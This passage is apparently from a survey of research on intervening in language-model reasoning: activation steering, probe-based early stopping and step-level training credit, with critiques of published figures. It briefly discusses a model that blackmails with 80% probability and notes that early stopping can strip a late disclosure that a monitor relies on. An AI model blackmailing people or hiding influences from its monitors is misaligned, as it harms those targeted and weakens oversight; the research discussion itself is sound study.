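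The two kinds of position could also give similar results because counterfactual importance measures the choices a model usually makes at a position, while an intervention can introduce a choice it rarely makes. Suppose the chance of blackmail is 80%, and the model has a 1% chance of writing an ethical objection that would lower it to 20%. The expected squared change in the chance of blackmail at that position is 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0036, about 2% of the outcome's total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The position looks unimportant by this measure, but inserting the objection there would prevent most of the blackmail.

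A developer who wants to change the outcome should therefore look for rare sentences with large effects as well as for important positions. The search can require many samples, since a sentence with a probability of 1% takes 100 draws on average to find.

### Changing how the model treats a step

A developer can push the model's activations towards doubt and let the model generate the words, instead of supplying the doubt as text. *VERS* (2026) tests this on 200 correct traces. One component describes the model's activations in words, the researchers edit the description, and another component converts both versions back into activations. The researchers then add a small multiple of the difference between the two sets of activations once, at a paragraph boundary.

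At ordinary boundaries, this edit raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random edit of the same size gave 6.5%. At boundaries where the model had originally written "Wait" next, an edit in the opposite direction lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random edit gave 94.1%. One small edit can change what the model writes next. But the test covers only the next 60 tokens, and a paragraph that opens with doubt may leave the answer unchanged.

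Zhao and colleagues used steering to change whether a model relies on a step already in the trace. Their True-Thinking Score measures how much a step affects confidence in the answer. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activation at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps. Adding this direction at every token of a step should make the model use that step more, and subtracting it should make the model use it less.

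They tested this on steps whose numbers they had changed. When the model had ignored the error and answered correctly, they added the direction to try to make it follow the error. When the error had misled the model, they subtracted the direction to try to restore the correct answer. The table shows how often the answer flipped on MATH problems at the most effective layer.

| Model | Follow the error: direction | Follow the error: random push | Ignore the error: direction | Ignore the error: random push |
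|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The evidence is strongest for the Qwen model. For Llama, a random push restored the correct answer almost as often as the direction did, so most of the effect may come from disturbing the faulty step. Picking the best layer also raises every figure in the table.

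The direction came from a different set of competition problems (AMC), so it is not specific to one dataset. Adding it increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. When a model had produced a correct self-check but still answered wrongly, steering with the direction at the best layer recovered up to about 51% of the correct answers.

To use this method, a developer has to know which step deserves more or less weight. Increasing the model's reliance on a faulty step makes the answer worse, as the first test shows. The judges and critics performed poorly, which suggests that consequential steps are hard to find.

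### Stopping when the answer seems settled

A developer can save tokens by stopping a trace once the model has committed to an answer. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on activations from MATH-500 traces to predict whether the model had no clear answer, a temporary answer or its final answer. They stopped a trace after two consecutive predictions of a final answer. They also tested the probes on AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond.

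| Model | MATH-500: stopped too early | MATH-500: tokens saved | Other benchmarks: stopped too early | Other benchmarks: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 35% | 3–20% | 6–35% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 16% | 55% | 0% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 48% | 0–21% | 13–55% |

The abstract reports savings of up to 55% with "negligible impact" on performance, while the conclusion reports savings of up to 35%. The 55% figure is for gemma on MATH-500, where 16% of traces stopped prematurely, although an appendix puts that rate at 5%.

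Gpt-oss-20b lost more accuracy than "negligible" suggests. On MATH-500, stopping at the first prediction of a final answer saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy, a fall from 80% to about 71%. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while saving only 6% of tokens. The probes still did better than cutting every trace at the same fixed percentage of its length.

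Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe's confidence reached a set threshold and used the probe's prediction as the answer. Their abstract reports token reductions of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, but the main text reports 68% on MMLU at a 95% confidence threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond at an 80% threshold, each with 97% of the original performance.

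Early stopping uses the model's current answer instead of the one it would eventually reach. It therefore works well on recall questions, where the two usually agree, and badly where the model still has mistakes to correct, as in many of Mo and colleagues' traces.

Stopping early can also remove text that a monitor needs. In the Scruples example, stopping at the point of commitment would have left the verdict unchanged but removed the late sentence that disclosed the expert's influence.

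### Training on single steps

Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in a trace the same credit, based on the final result. If only a few steps matter, most of it goes to steps that had no effect. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each step matters.

1. Take the prefix just before a step and make the model answer at once.
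2. Train a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step after that prefix, while keeping its other predictions close to the original.
3. Show the copy the same prefix and measure how much its confidence in the same answer has changed.

With ℓ for the original model's average log probability per token of the answer a, and ℓ′ for the altered copy's, the credit of step n is

cₙ = | ℓ(a | prefix before n) − ℓ′(a | prefix before n) |.

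Keeping the prefix and answer fixed prevents the model from making up for the lost step in later text. But the answer is forced, so early in a trace it may be only a guess.

Altering the model separately for every step is too slow during reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore scored the steps of 1,000 correct traces per model, labelled the top 40% as important, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. The reward in reinforcement learning is higher for short correct traces. When a correct trace has an above-average reward, its unimportant steps get less credit. Important steps get no penalty if a correct trace's reward is below average, which is usually because the trace is long.

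The table shows average accuracy and length on six mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models.

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Length penalty without step credit | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| Step credit from attention | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| Interventional step credit | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

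The method shortened the 7B model's responses by 62%, but a length penalty without step credit produced most of the accuracy gain. Compared with the length penalty alone, interventional credit raised accuracy by only 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points, but it shortened responses by a further 18% and 41%. Its main benefit is therefore identifying text the model can leave out.

Li and colleagues chose to label 40% of steps as important, so their results do not show that 40% of steps matter. In tests on the 1.5B model, labelling 50% as important gave higher accuracy and longer responses, while labelling 30% gave shorter responses. This looks more like a gradual trade-off between accuracy and length than a clean division between necessary and unnecessary steps.

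Training can also target the place where a trace goes wrong. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how to reason, such as which language to use. An editor finds the first violation and replaces a few words. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the trace complies. The training then targets only the corrections, which average fewer than two tokens each.

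On ReasonIF, a benchmark of such instructions, training on a fixed set of corrections raised compliance from 13% to 87%, and continually correcting the model's latest mistakes raised it to 97%. Reinforcement learning on whole traces reached 64%. Training the model to imitate every token of the same corrected traces that produced the 87% reached only 40%. The difference between 40% and 87% must come from concentrating the training on the corrected tokens.

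This approach is well suited to instructions about which language to reason in, because an editor can see the violation and the model tends to continue in the language it has started. Even so, in the paper's example, where the model was asked to reason in Chinese, the editor had to make several replacements before the model kept to Chinese by itself. If forty slightly biased sentences led a model to a wrong answer, the editor would have no obvious first mistake to correct.
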